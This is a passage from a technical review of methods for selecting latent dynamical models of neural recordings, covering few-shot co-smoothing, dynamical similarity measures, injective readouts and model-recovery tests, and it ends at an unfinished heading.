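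Ordinary DSA also mixes a system's own dynamics with the effects of its inputs. In *InputDSA*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) fit a rule with a separate term for each, $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$, where $u_t$ is the input. They simulated networks with two possible internal rules and two ways of receiving input. In one example, InputDSA scored 0.94 and ordinary DSA 0.6 on how well their distances separated the internal rules, where 1 is best. This matters for LFADS because one model might reproduce a change in activity through its generator and another through an inferred input. The method assumes that inputs add to the state, and it can have trouble separating the two terms when the input depends on the state.

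The most serious criticism concerns what the distance means. Two systems have the same dynamics, in the strict sense called conjugacy, if some relabelling $h$ of the states turns one rule into the other:

$$h(f(x)) = g(h(x))$$

DSA searches over rotations and reflections of the fitted matrices instead of relabellings of the states. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) prove in *Beyond DSA* that a rotation can perfectly match the operators of some systems with different dynamics, and that no rotation can match the operators of some systems with the same dynamics.

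They demonstrated the second failure by taking a system that shrinks steadily towards a point and relabelling its states with smooth but increasingly wavy functions, which leave the dynamics the same. The DSA distance, scaled for the number of dimensions, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8. Their replacement, conjugacy-based similarity analysis, searches only over relabellings of the states, and its distance stayed below about 0.08. But they gave it a family of functions that included the correct relabelling, and an analyst comparing LFADS models would not know that relabelling.

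*Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) takes a related approach and learns a smooth, nonlinear change of coordinates between two models. It aligns the rules for how each model's state changes over time, without simulating trajectories. One could apply it to the LFADS generator but not to STNDT, which has no such rule.

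## Breaking the tie by refitting the decoder on few trials

Cross-decoding ranks tied models only against one another, so the ranking can change with the pool. Dabholkar and Barak wanted a score that, like co-smoothing, depends on one model alone, so that a benchmark could adopt it. They proposed few-shot co-smoothing, which keeps a model's encoder but replaces its decoder with a new one fitted on a small number of trials. A few trials are enough to fit the new decoder if the latents contain little beyond what the neurons' activity requires. When the latents contain a lot more, the decoder has more to learn from the same data and makes larger errors.

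### The procedure

The method needs a third group of neurons besides the held-in and held-out ones. Dabholkar and Barak call the new group the $k$-out neurons because the new decoder is fitted to $k$ trials.

1. Train the encoder $f$ and decoder $g$ as usual, on all the training trials. After a sweep, this step is already complete.
2. Freeze $f$ and compute the latents for the training and test trials.
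3. Draw $k$ training trials at random. Fit a new decoder $g'$ that predicts the $k$-out neurons from the latents in those trials.
4. Apply $g'$ to the latents of the test trials and compute the co-smoothing score of its predictions, $Q^k$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for $s$ random sets of trials and average the scores:

$$\langle Q^k \rangle = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s} Q^k_j$$

The new decoder has the same form as the old one. For LFADS and STNDT, it is a Poisson regression, in which the log of each neuron's rate is a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant. A penalty of strength $\alpha$ on the squared weights keeps the fit stable. For a hidden Markov model, the new decoder estimates how often each neuron fires in each state.

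All the models should get the same sets of $k$ trials, so that no model benefits from easier trials. Dabholkar and Barak built this into their version of the benchmark's software.

The few-shot score supplements co-smoothing. Used alone, it would favour models that omit true latents, as the column mean does, so the analyst should use it only to compare models that tie on co-smoothing.

### Duplicate states divide the data

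Dabholkar and Barak explain the effect with a small example. Each trial has two time bins, and the teacher stays in one state throughout, so a neuron fires with the same probability $B^*$ in both bins. The two students each have two states. The good student gives each state a probability of one half in both bins. The bad student is always in state 1 in the first bin and state 2 in the second, so its latents change over time even though the teacher's don't.

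Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the numbers of trials, out of $k$, in which the neuron fired in the first and second bins. The refitted firing probabilities are

$$\text{good: } \hat B_1 = \hat B_2 = \frac{C_1 + C_2}{2k}, \qquad \text{bad: } \hat B_1 = \frac{C_1}{k}, \quad \hat B_2 = \frac{C_2}{k}$$

All of these estimates are correct on average. But the good student's estimate uses $2k$ observations, while each of the bad student's uses only $k$ and so has twice the variance:

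$$\text{good: } \frac{B^*(1-B^*)}{2k}, \qquad \text{bad: } \frac{B^*(1-B^*)}{k}$$

To see what this costs, take the expected log-likelihood of a new observation when the decoder predicts $\hat B$:

$$\ell(\hat B) = B^*\log \hat B + (1-B^*)\log(1-\hat B)$$

This is highest at $\hat B = B^*$, where its slope is zero and its second derivative is $-1/[B^*(1-B^*)]$. For small errors, the average loss is therefore half the variance divided by $B^*(1-B^*)$:

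$$\text{good: } \frac{1}{4k}, \qquad \text{bad: } \frac{1}{2k}$$

Dabholkar and Barak print $1/(2k)$ and $1/k$ because the last step of their derivation drops a factor of one half, which doesn't affect the ratio of two. With that factor restored, the losses are 0.025 and 0.05 nats per bin at $k = 10$. At $k = 1{,}000$ they are 0.00025 and 0.0005, so the difference is barely visible when the decoder is fitted on many trials.

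Both losses follow from the standard approximation that estimating $P$ parameters from $n$ observations lowers the log-likelihood of each new observation by about $P/(2n)$. The good student effectively has to estimate one parameter from $2k$ observations, and the bad student has to estimate two.

The same rule applies to the earlier eight-state student, which has a copy of each of the teacher's four states. Its predictions are identical to the teacher's, but refitting can distinguish the two. A trial has ten bins, so $k$ trials give $10k$ observations of each neuron. If the held-in spikes reveal the state almost with certainty, refitting a decoder to the teacher's latents means estimating four probabilities per neuron, which adds $4/(20k) = 1/(5k)$ to the loss per bin. The student's latents require eight, which adds $2/(5k)$.

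Spare states barely worsen the few-shot score if the student rarely enters them, because they take little data from the other states and affect few predictions. The 10-state student with the correct cycle can therefore have a better few-shot score than the 8-state student with the side branch.

### Surplus dimensions in a regression

For continuous latents, Dabholkar and Barak analysed a linear regression. The true latent is a single number $z^*$ with variance 1, and the recorded activity is $z^*$ plus observation noise. The student's latents have $p$ coordinates. One is $z^*$, and the others are independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, representing the extraneous dynamics. A perfect decoder would put a weight of 1 on $z^*$ and 0 on the others.

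The new decoder has to find these weights from $k$ samples. When $k$ is smaller than $p$, infinitely many sets of weights fit the samples perfectly. Minimum-norm regression picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. In a small sample, some of the noise coordinates happen to resemble the signal, so the solution gives them part of the weight that belongs to $z^*$. The predictions are wrong on new trials because those coordinates no longer resemble the signal.

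Let $\gamma = p/k$. When $\gamma > 1$ and both numbers are large, the squared error has a bias term of

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\gamma(\gamma - 1)}{\left(\gamma - 1 + 1/\sigma^2\right)^2}$$

With twice as many coordinates as samples, $\gamma = 2$. If the extraneous coordinates have the same variance as the signal, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and the bias is $2/(1+1)^2 = 0.5$, which is half the error of a decoder that always predicts the mean. If $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the bias is $2/(1+10)^2$, or about 0.017. Low-variance coordinates add less bias because fitting the samples with them would require large weights, which the minimum-norm rule avoids.

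The error also has a term from observation noise. The table gives both terms for 50 coordinates and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3:

| Samples, $k$ | $\gamma$ | Bias if $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ | Bias if $\sigma^2 = 1$ | Error from observation noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.249 | 0.900 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.102 | 0.800 | 0.023 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.017 | 0.500 | 0.090 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
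| 500 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |

(For $\gamma > 1$, the noise term here is $\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2/(\gamma-1)$. Dabholkar and Barak print an extra factor of $\gamma$, which doesn't follow from the equations before it.)

Once $k$ exceeds $p$, the bias is zero and the remaining error is the noise term, $\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2\,p/(k-p)$, which depends on the number of extraneous coordinates but not on their variance. With 100 samples, a student with 50 coordinates has an error of 0.09, while one with only the true coordinate has an error of about 0.0009. When $k$ is close to $p$, the noise term becomes extremely large.

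In this theory $k$ counts samples, but in the real refits it counts trials. A maze trial has 35 time bins, so 64 trials give 2,240 samples, probably more than the number of latent dimensions. Neighbouring bins are not independent, so the effective number of samples is lower. Even so, the error added by fitting extra parameters probably explains the results on real recordings better than the minimum-norm bias does.

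Dabholkar and Barak also analysed a classifier that averages $k$ examples of each of two classes and assigns a new example to the nearer average. Here too, extraneous noise raises the error, and the effect fades gradually as $k$ grows. If each class has noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in $M$ extraneous dimensions, a direct calculation gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about $\sqrt{k/M}/\sigma^2$. With $M = 20$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the classifier is wrong about 16% of the time for $k = 20$ and 2% for $k = 80$. (They print $\sqrt{Mk}/\sigma^2$, which can't be right, because adding extraneous dimensions would then make the classifier more accurate.)

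### Results with known teachers

In their hidden Markov experiment, Dabholkar and Barak computed a 6-shot score for the students that tied with the teacher. The score had a strong negative correlation with the error in predicting a student's latents from the teacher's, so students with more extraneous dynamics scored lower. The 6-shot score was not correlated with ordinary co-smoothing.

The linear Gaussian models gave a similar result with a different measure. Among students with a high test log-likelihood, the squared error of a decoder refitted on ten trials was closely related to the teacher-to-student error.

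The 30 autoencoders in the published version of the study, from December 2025, are a harder case. Their teacher is a recurrent network that stores the last pulse on each of two input channels, so its latents settle into four stable states. The students have 3 to 64 latent dimensions. A representative bad student had the four states but also varied along a third direction that the task didn't require. Among the students with high co-smoothing, the 2-shot score was again negatively correlated with the teacher-to-student error. Each trial has 500 time bins, so even two trials provide 1,000.

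These experiments cover three kinds of model, with both discrete and continuous latents, but the synthetic data always had exactly the kind of noise that the decoder assumed.

### Results on monkey recordings

In the preprint, Dabholkar and Barak tested the score on the maze recording, using the LFADS and STNDT models that tied within each architecture. With no teacher available, they compared the score with each model's column mean, which is its average error as a target of cross-decoding. In both architectures, models with a higher 128-shot score had a lower column mean, while ordinary co-smoothing was unrelated to the column mean. The result also held when they pooled the two architectures and kept only the models that scored between 0.348 and 0.355.

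One recording is weak evidence, and they listed this as a limitation. The published version covers four recordings from the Neural Latents Benchmark: the maze task, continuous reaching to random targets, reproducing time intervals, and reaching with unexpected bumps to the arm. The few-shot score was negatively correlated with the column mean across these recordings. But the new analysis uses only STNDT, so the evidence for LFADS still comes from one recording.

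The published version gives a striking example from the maze data:

| STNDT model | Co-smoothing | 64-shot co-smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.341 | 0.292 |
| Bad | 0.342 | 0.012 |

An analyst who picked the model with the higher co-smoothing score would choose the bad one. With a decoder fitted on 64 trials, that model predicts the neurons barely better than their mean rates do, while the good model keeps about 86% of its original score. Trials of the same reach also cluster better in the good model's latents, and its trajectories are smoother.

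Dabholkar and Barak then used the latents of these two models to classify whether a trial had barriers. The bad model did worse, especially when the classifier used only the two directions with the most variance. This check is valuable because it uses information from outside the models, but it compares only two models chosen for their contrast.

The published analysis also used a much looser definition of a tie. It kept every model that scored more than 80% of the best score, a tolerance of at least 0.068 on the maze data, compared with 0.013 for STNDT in the preprint. The column mean is less reliable with so wide a tolerance. But ordinary co-smoothing was still relatively uncorrelated with the column mean, so differences in co-smoothing are unlikely to explain the few-shot result.

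### A second proxy for the truth

A more basic objection is that the column mean is only a stand-in for the truth and misses features that all the models share. The few-shot score could penalise such a feature, but the penalty would lower every model's score, so the feature might not show up in the ranking either.

The published version therefore adds a second stand-in, cycle consistency, which earlier work had proposed. It measures how well a linear regression can recover a model's latents from that model's own predicted rates, and the error is again $1 - R^2$. If the latents include a dimension that doesn't affect the rates, the regression can't recover it and the error rises.

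Cycle consistency needs only one model, so it doesn't depend on the pool. For the autoencoders with a known teacher, both cycle consistency and the column mean were highly correlated with the true teacher-to-student error. On the four monkey recordings, few-shot scores were negatively correlated with both.

This makes it less likely that the few-shot result is an artefact of the pool. But cycle consistency treats the predicted rates as the true dynamics, as Dabholkar and Barak acknowledge. Their regression also uses only the held-out neurons' rates. The interval-timing recording has 14 of these neurons, so a linear regression can recover at most 14 dimensions of the latents. A dimension that matters only for the held-in neurons would count as extraneous. Because the decoder makes the logarithm of each rate a linear function of the latents, a regression on the rates themselves can also leave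 some error even when nothing is extraneous.

### Choosing the number of trials

A smaller $k$ separates good models from bad ones more clearly, but it makes each refit noisier. For the hidden Markov students, Dabholkar and Barak found that a $k$ of about 6 gave the best correlation with the true error.

Real recordings need many more trials. Dabholkar and Barak refitted decoders to LFADS models of the maze data, varying the number of trials $k$. At 32 trials and below, the scores were negative, so the new decoders predicted worse than each neuron's mean rate. At 4 trials, the scores were even lower and varied by orders of magnitude from one set of trials to the next. Of the values they tried, 128 was the smallest that gave positive, stable scores.

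The parameter rule from the two-state example shows roughly why. If a neuron fires $n_{sp}$ spikes in the $k$ trials and the decoder has $P$ weights for it, the refit lowers the score by about

$$\frac{P}{2\,n_{sp}\log 2} \text{ bits per spike}$$

Suppose a model has 100 latent dimensions and an ordinary score of 0.36, and a neuron fires five spikes per trial. With 32 trials, the score drops by 0.45, to about −0.09. With 128 trials, it drops by 0.11, to 0.25. The rule ignores the penalty on the weights and breaks down for very small $k$, but it explains how a model with an excellent co-smoothing score can get a negative few-shot score even if nothing is wrong with its latents.

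Neurons that don't fire at all in the $k$ trials cause worse failures. Suppose a neuron's true rate is 0.1 spikes per bin, but the new decoder has seen no spikes from it and so predicts 0.0001. The neuron's co-smoothing score on the test trials is then about −8.5 bits per spike, and a few such neurons can dominate the average.

For this reason, the rule in the published version is to use the smallest $k$ at which the chance of drawing a silent neuron is close to zero. The analyst can calculate this chance from the spike counts before looking at any model. For instance, a neuron with Poisson counts averaging 0.05 spikes per trial will be silent in all of 64 trials 4% of the time, and in all of 128 trials 0.2% of the time. The right $k$ therefore depends on the recording and on which neurons are in the $k$-out group.

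Too large a $k$ is also a problem, though it is harder to notice. As $k$ grows, the new decoder approaches the best one possible for the latents, so few-shot scores end up close to ordinary co-smoothing scores and ranking models by them adds no new information.

### Choosing the number of repeats and the penalty

The number of repeats, $s$, determines how precisely one knows the average. The preprint divided the training trials into separate sets of $k$, which gives 13 repeats for 128-shot scores on the maze data. The published version uses five times as many repeats as there are separate sets:

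$$s = \left\lfloor \frac{5\,S_{\text{train}}}{k} \right\rfloor$$

Here $S_{\text{train}}$ is the number of training trials. For 64-shot scores on the maze data, $s$ is 134. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the average is 0.014 with 13 repeats and 0.004 with 134. The second figure is too low because each trial appears in about five of the sets, so the scores are not independent. A better way to compare two models is to compute the difference between their scores on each set of trials and look at how much that difference varies.

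The last setting is the penalty, $\alpha$. Dabholkar and Barak used 0.001 in both versions but described the choice differently. In the preprint, they say they chose $k$ and $\alpha$ to distinguish the models in their set, so that some scored moderate or high and others low. This is a weakness because settings chosen to spread the scores apart can exaggerate a small difference, and another analyst might find settings at which the models look alike. Choosing settings this way doesn't by itself create a correlation with the column mean, but an analyst who tried many settings could find such a correlation by chance.

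The published version instead uses the smallest $\alpha$ that keeps the fitting stable. With this rule and the one about silent neurons, the analyst can choose both settings without looking at which models win. Refits take little compute, so the analyst can then repeat the ranking at half and twice the chosen $k$ and at a few values of $\alpha$. A model that comes first at only one combination of $k$ and $\alpha$ is not a convincing winner.

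### The scale of the latents

Another problem is that the few-shot score can depend on the scale of the latents. Multiplying all of a model's latents by 10 and dividing its decoder weights by 10 leaves its predictions and co-smoothing score unchanged. But the decoder refitted on few trials then also needs weights ten times smaller, which makes the penalty on squared weights a hundred times weaker. This is equivalent to reducing $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.00001.

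Differences in scale between a model's latents also matter. In the regression example, reducing the variance of the extraneous coordinates from 1 to 0.1 cut the bias from 0.5 to 0.017, although every coordinate still carried the same information. In the Poisson regression, the penalty roughly halves the weight of a latent whose variance is $\alpha$ divided by the neuron's mean rate. For a neuron with 0.1 spikes per bin and $\alpha = 0.001$, that variance is 0.01. The decoder makes little use of extraneous latents whose variance is well below this.

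Some sensitivity of this kind is reasonable, because an invented feature with high variance is more likely to mislead an analyst. But two models can differ in scale because of their weight penalties or normalisation layers, which are unrelated to the dynamics. And if few-shot co-smoothing became a training target, a model could improve its score by shrinking its extraneous latents without removing them.

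The analyst can check for an effect of scale by whitening every model's latents and computing the scores again. If the ranking changes, the original result depended on scale. Whitening doesn't require the $k$-out neurons, so it can use all the training trials. As with cross-decoding, the analyst should first drop dimensions with negligible variance.

### Reused neurons and weak latents

The hidden Markov experiment had a separate group of 50 $k$-out neurons. On the monkey recordings and in the recurrent-network experiment, Dabholkar and Barak reused the held-out neurons, mainly to keep the existing benchmark scores comparable. In these two cases, the encoder had already learned from all the training trials to produce latents that predict these neurons. The refit then tests how well a decoder can relearn that relationship from few trials, which is easier than learning to predict neurons that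 played no part in training.

At the extreme, an encoder could give each held-out neuron its own latent, equal to the neuron's log rate. The new decoder would then need only one weight per neuron, even though the latents revealed little about shared dynamics. An analyst planning a new sweep can avoid this by setting aside a third group of neurons before training, but this leaves fewer neurons for the encoder and means the co-smoothing scores can't be compared with published ones.

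The few-shot score is also biased towards models that leave out true latents. In the example with five spikes per trial, each latent dimension lowers the score by about 0.002 bits per spike at 64 trials, so a true latent that improves the neuron's prediction by less than that lowers the score overall. With a tolerance of 0.005, a model that missed this latent could still count as tied, and it would then win the tie-break. More generally, the score can't distinguish an invented latent from a true one that doesn't affect the $k$-out neurons.

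The same refit suits LFADS and STNDT, but Dabholkar and Barak warn that if a model's decoder has many layers or assumes a different kind of noise, a low score may only mean that the decoder is hard to fit on a few trials.

### Work since the preprint

No one seems to have independently replicated the method yet, and researchers still use ordinary co-smoothing to judge latents. In 2026, for example, Huml and colleagues described co-smoothing as reflecting the quality of the learned population-level representation.

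The concern behind few-shot co-smoothing has more support. Versteeg and colleagues, who built the toolkit of simulated datasets, warn that invented features can improve reconstruction on validation data as well as training data, so ranking models by reconstruction can favour the wrong ones. For recordings where the truth is unknown, their toolkit includes co-smoothing and cycle consistency.

They also describe a failure, which they call dynamical misattribution, that few-shot co-smoothing would not detect. A model that infers external inputs, as LFADS does, can have accurate latents and still be wrong about the dynamics, because it uses the inputs to push the state along the right path. The new decoder receives only the latents, so its score is the same whether the model's internal rule or its inferred inputs produced them.

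*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) found a similar gap in models trained on simulations of a single neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe how channels in the neuron's membrane open and close, and the study tested whether a model's latents revealed the channels' hidden state. Models that recovered this state about equally well could have very different errors in their dynamics. The study also gives a reason not to minimise the number of latents too strictly. Most of the variance lay in three directions, but additional coordinates improved recovery of the hidden state under new stimulation protocols.

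Rollout accuracy, which *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) reports alongside reconstruction, tests the dynamics more directly. The encoder supplies only the initial state, the model runs forward without further data, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the recorded activity. On neural recordings, the encoder receives only activity from before the stimulation. One could compute this score for LFADS with its inferred inputs switched off, but not for STNDT. A model that relies on inferred inputs to correct its path would score worse, but rollout accuracy, like co-smoothing, can't detect extraneous latents that leave the predictions unchanged.

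## Testing the procedure on known dynamics and on repeated data

Cross-decoding and few-shot co-smoothing can each single out one of the tied models, but neither shows how often that choice is right. To check the choice before interpreting the model, an analyst can refit on separate parts of the recording and see whether the same dynamics appear each time. The analyst can also run the whole procedure on simulated data with known dynamics and count how often it recovers them.

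### Extra wells that validation misses

Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, developed the check on repeated data. They used a class of models that can take many shapes but is easy to interpret. The latent is a single number $x$, which moves like a ball on a hilly landscape while random noise pushes it about:

$$\dot{x} = -D\,\Phi'(x) + \sqrt{2D}\,\xi(t)$$

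The potential $\Phi(x)$ is the height of the landscape, $\xi(t)$ is the noise, and $D$ is the noise strength. A neuron fires randomly at a rate that depends on $x$. Each valley in the potential, called a well, is an attractor, so an analyst can read the hypothesis about the circuit directly from the potential's shape.

Gradient descent adjusts the whole shape of $\Phi$ to make the recorded spikes more probable, and every step gives a new candidate model. On synthetic spikes, the candidates first approached the true potential and then developed spurious features, such as extra wells, from fitting the noise in a finite sample. When Genkin and Engel drew fresh data at every step, the fit recovered the true potential reliably.

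Validation data didn't expose the problem. The validated likelihood improved quickly and then stayed almost level over many steps, and the true potential and many false ones lay on this plateau. Even the overfitted models generated spike trains whose basic statistics were almost indistinguishable from the true model's.

A shallow extra well has little effect on the score because it barely changes where the latent spends its time. In this model, the time the latent spends near $x$ is proportional to $e^{-\Phi(x)}$, so a dip of depth 0.1 in a flat stretch of the potential makes the latent only about 10% more likely to be at the bottom of the dip than beside it. The spikes barely change, but an analyst who counts wells would report another attractor.

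Genkin and Engel repeated the simulation with new samples from the same true model, each time choosing the model with the highest validated likelihood. On some samples the chosen model matched the true one, and on others it had spurious features. This is the overfitting in model selection that Cawley and Talbot described. Common forms of regularisation did not remove it.

### Comparing models of equal complexity

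The remedy relies on true features recurring in every sample, while features fitted to noise differ. But the same feature can appear early in one fit and late in another, so comparing models after equal numbers of steps would be misleading. Genkin and Engel compared models of equal complexity, which they defined as the negative entropy of the latent's trajectories. It rises as the potential gains structure. The method works like this:

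1. Divide the data into two halves, and divide each half into training and validation trials.
2. Run gradient descent on each half and save the potential at every step.
3. Compute the complexity of every saved potential.
4. Compare potentials of equal complexity from the two halves.
5. Choose the most complex pair that still agrees.

On synthetic data, the potentials from different samples overlapped tightly up to the complexity of the true model and diverged beyond it. The potentials at that complexity closely matched the true potential.

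Genkin and Engel then applied the method to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys performing a fixation task. Spiking there alternates irregularly between vigorous and faint episodes. Earlier studies had fitted two models, one with abrupt switches between two states and one with smooth fluctuations. Both could divide the spikes into episodes, but neither could be used to determine whether the activity fluctuates around a single attractor or moves between several.

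The models with the best validated likelihood differed between parts of the data, but those at the complexity boundary agreed on a potential with two wells, which suggests that the cortex switches between two semi-stable states. Genkin and Engel fitted each recording channel separately. The episodes are largely synchronous across the population, so the channels should give similar potentials, and they did.

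This is good evidence that the second well isn't noise in one sample. It is weaker evidence for the description as a whole, because every fit assumed a one-dimensional latent variable in a potential. Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues later inferred a population's dynamics together with the function relating each neuron's firing to the population's state, in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in premotor cortex* (2023).

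### Repeating a sweep on half the trials

The complexity measure does not apply directly to LFADS or STNDT. Genkin and Engel point out that the usual measures for neural networks describe what an architecture could fit, but the comparison requires the complexity of a particular fitted model. They call this a significant unsolved problem. The number of latent dimensions is a poor substitute, since the 10-state hidden Markov student had cleaner dynamics than the 8-state one.

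The analyst can still run a simpler version by splitting the maze recording into halves, each with about 860 training trials. They can train models with the chosen setting on each half, using several seeds, and compare a property such as the latents' rotation frequency. The calculation that separated the effects of settings and seeds can also separate the effects of halves and seeds. If models from different halves differ more than models from the same half, the property depends on the sample of trials and the analyst shouldn't interpret it.

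Agreement between the halves is harder to interpret, because a feature that comes from the architecture or training settings can appear in both. For example, Kurtkaya and colleagues found that high learning rates favour limit cycles, so two networks trained at the same high rate could both have a limit cycle whether or not the brain has one. Halving the data also makes weak features harder to detect, so some that disappear may be real.

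### Recurrent networks with accurate predictions and wrong latents

Simulated data can expose errors that every half of a recording would share. In *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, Sedler, Versteeg and Pandarinath (2022) used simulated data to test whether the choice of architecture causes such errors. They simulated spikes from ten neurons driven by the Arneodo system, a mildly chaotic set of equations with three variables. They trained two kinds of autoencoder that differed in how they updated the latent state. One used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network. The other used a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), in which a small network computes the change in the state and adds it to the current state.

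Their main measure of the latents was state $R^2$, which is one minus the cross-decoding error from teacher to student. A low state $R^2$ therefore indicates extraneous dynamics.

The GRU models needed ten dimensions to predict as well as a neural ODE with three. Their state $R^2$ never exceeded 0.69 with any number of dimensions, while the three-dimensional neural ODE reached 0.94. A GRU can represent a more complicated rule only by adding units, and every unit is another latent dimension. A neural ODE computes the change in its state with a network that can be made larger without adding latent dimensions. In further tests, replacing this network with a simple recurrent layer hurt predictions about as much as no longer adding the change to the current state.

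Sedler and colleagues also compared the models' fixed points with the true ones. The eigenvalues of the rule, linearised around a fixed point, show whether nearby states approach it, leave it or circle it. All the models that predicted well had the expected number of fixed points near the data, but in the large GRUs these points had many extra attracting directions. Counting the fixed points would not have revealed these extra directions, which let trajectories start far from the true path and drift towards it.

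An analyst using neural ODEs still has to choose among models. Neural ODEs with ten dimensions tended to develop extra oscillations. For the Arneodo system and one other, the likelihood levelled off at the true number of dimensions, which would help an analyst choose the size. For the more chaotic Lorenz system, which also has three variables, models with five or ten dimensions predicted noticeably better than those with three. Sedler and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions help correct small errors in the starting state, which grow quickly in a chaotic system.

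### Injective readouts

A decoder is injective if different latent states always give different firing rates. Model C's decoder is not injective because it does not use the third coordinate. The decoders of the hidden Markov students with duplicate states are not injective either.

Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery*, argue that with decoders of this kind, a model can improve its predictions by inventing dynamics that the real system lacks. A coordinate with no direct effect on the rates can still influence how the other coordinates move later, so it can serve as extra memory.

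Their model, ODIN, combines a neural ODE with a decoder that is approximately injective. The decoder pads the latent state with zeros until it has one number per neuron, and then changes these numbers in 20 small steps:

$$r_0 = (z, 0, \dots, 0), \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k + 0.1\,h(r_k)$$

Here $h$ is a small network, and $r_{20}$ contains the logarithms of the firing rates. If each step is small enough, two different states cannot end at the same rates, and the model can recover the latents by running the steps backwards.

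Versteeg and colleagues tested ODIN on spikes from the Arneodo system, with a nonlinear relation between the latents and the rates. They trained 75 models, using five seeds for each combination of three decoder types and five latent sizes. With three latent dimensions, the true number, the average state $R^2$ was 0.70 with a linear decoder, 0.89 with an ordinary neural network decoder, and 0.93 with ODIN. Adding dimensions quickly made the ordinary network's latents less accurate, while ODIN's stayed accurate. Another kind of injective decoder gave similar results, so the benefit probably comes from injectivity rather than the details of ODIN.

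In a separate test with a linear relation, about six of the ten dimensions in the largest linear-decoder models had no effect on the predicted rates. These models still predicted better than those with three dimensions.

On the maze recording, ODIN with ten dimensions reached a co-smoothing score of 0.333. AutoLFADS scored 0.237 with ten dimensions but scored higher than ODIN with 100. Pei and colleagues reported 0.346 for AutoLFADS, although they used a longer stretch of each trial. If both architectures had been pooled, a tolerance of 0.005 would probably have excluded ODIN. An analyst with good reason to require an injective decoder would do better to sweep only models that have one and define ties among those models.

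Requiring injectivity narrows the candidates but has limitations. A model can still shrink an invented feature until it has only a tiny effect on the rates. The requirement also rules out a true state that none of the recorded neurons reflects at that moment, which is possible when a recording includes fewer than 200 neurons. ODIN also cannot infer inputs from other brain areas.

### Simulated circuits that perform tasks

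Chaotic systems such as the Arneodo system are convenient tests because their equations are known, but they perform no task and usually receive no input. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with recurrent networks trained on tasks. Its simulator records a network's hidden units while the network performs its task, treats a sample of those units as neurons, and draws random spikes from their scaled activity. Users can change the number of neurons and the type of noise.

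The benchmark began with three datasets. The published version of October 2026 has five and a new name, the Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit.

| Dataset | What the teacher does | Particular difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Three-bit flip-flop | Remembers the last pulse on each of three channels | Few, which makes it a good first test |
| MultiTask | Performs 15 cognitive tasks | Fixed points change between phases of a task |
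| RandomTarget | Moves a simulated arm with six muscles | Feedback from the arm mixes with the network's own dynamics |
| PhaseCodedMemory | Stores a cue in the timing of an oscillation | Sparse spikes and a changing input |
| ChaoticDelayedMatching | Compares two cues across a delay | Nearly chaotic activity |

The toolkit measures prediction, extraneous latents and inferred inputs separately. When the teacher is known, it compares the model's firing rates, latents and inputs directly with the teacher's. Without a known teacher, it uses co-smoothing to measure prediction and cycle consistency to detect extraneous latents, but it has no way to check the inferred inputs.

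Versteeg and colleagues trained 35 neural ODEs on the flip-flop data, five at each of seven sizes from 2 to 64 dimensions, and gave them the true inputs. The smallest models missed real features, and the largest had spurious ones. Co-smoothing closely tracked the accuracy of the rates, and cycle consistency closely tracked state $R^2$. This supports using the two measures together on real recordings, although the simulator and the measure of cycle consistency both assumed a linear relation between the latents and the log rates. A Princeton senior thesis, *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* (2025), added a decision task and found that state $R^2$ and cycle consistency were reliable for low-dimensional models, and that models could fit the data without reproducing the teacher's timescales.

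On the PhaseCodedMemory data, larger LFADS models predicted better but had less accurate latents. Rate $R^2$ rose from 0.68 to 0.77, while state $R^2$ fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Even this 0.05 drop in state $R^2$ affected the interpretation. The teacher stored the cue in the timing of its oscillation, but the LFADS latents made it look as if the teacher used different levels of firing.

A more serious problem was dynamical misattribution, the failure described earlier in which inferred inputs produce activity that the dynamics should generate. Versteeg and colleagues trained LFADS models on the flip-flop data without the true inputs, varying the penalty that keeps inferred inputs close to their assumed distribution. Many models with high co-smoothing and cycle consistency inferred very poor inputs. One had latent activity almost identical to the teacher's but none of the stable fixed points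 that store the three bits.

### More flexible fits can hide the right model

*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) measured how often a complete selection procedure identifies the true model, which none of these experiments did. It tested models of human judgement. Avitan and Golan took 20 neural networks trained on images and fitted a linear transformation of each network's internal activity to 4.5 million choices in which people had picked the odd one out of three pictures.

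They then used each fitted network in turn to simulate new choices, adjusting the randomness to match how much people disagreed. They fitted all 20 networks to the simulated choices from scratch and selected the one that best predicted choices on new pictures. They ran 600 simulations for each dataset size and counted how often the selected network was the one that had generated the data.

With 4.2 million simulated training choices, the procedure identified the network that had generated the data in just under 80% of cases. With 100,000, it did so in fewer than half. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. The errors were systematic, in that the procedure often chose one network for data that another had generated. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help.

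Avitan and Golan repeated the test with less flexible transformations. The range ran from leaving the networks' activity unchanged to allowing any linear mixture of it. More flexibility improved predictions of the human choices but made the true network harder to identify. Networks were especially hard to recover from their own data when the fitting changed their activity a lot.

These percentages apply to one set of networks and one behavioural task, so they don't predict the success rate of an LFADS sweep. But the same risk exists whenever each model has a flexible decoder fitted to the data, because the decoder can compensate for differences between the latents. The method of simulating, refitting and counting also applies to sweeps.

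### A recovery test for the whole sweep

For the maze recording, the test could work as follows:

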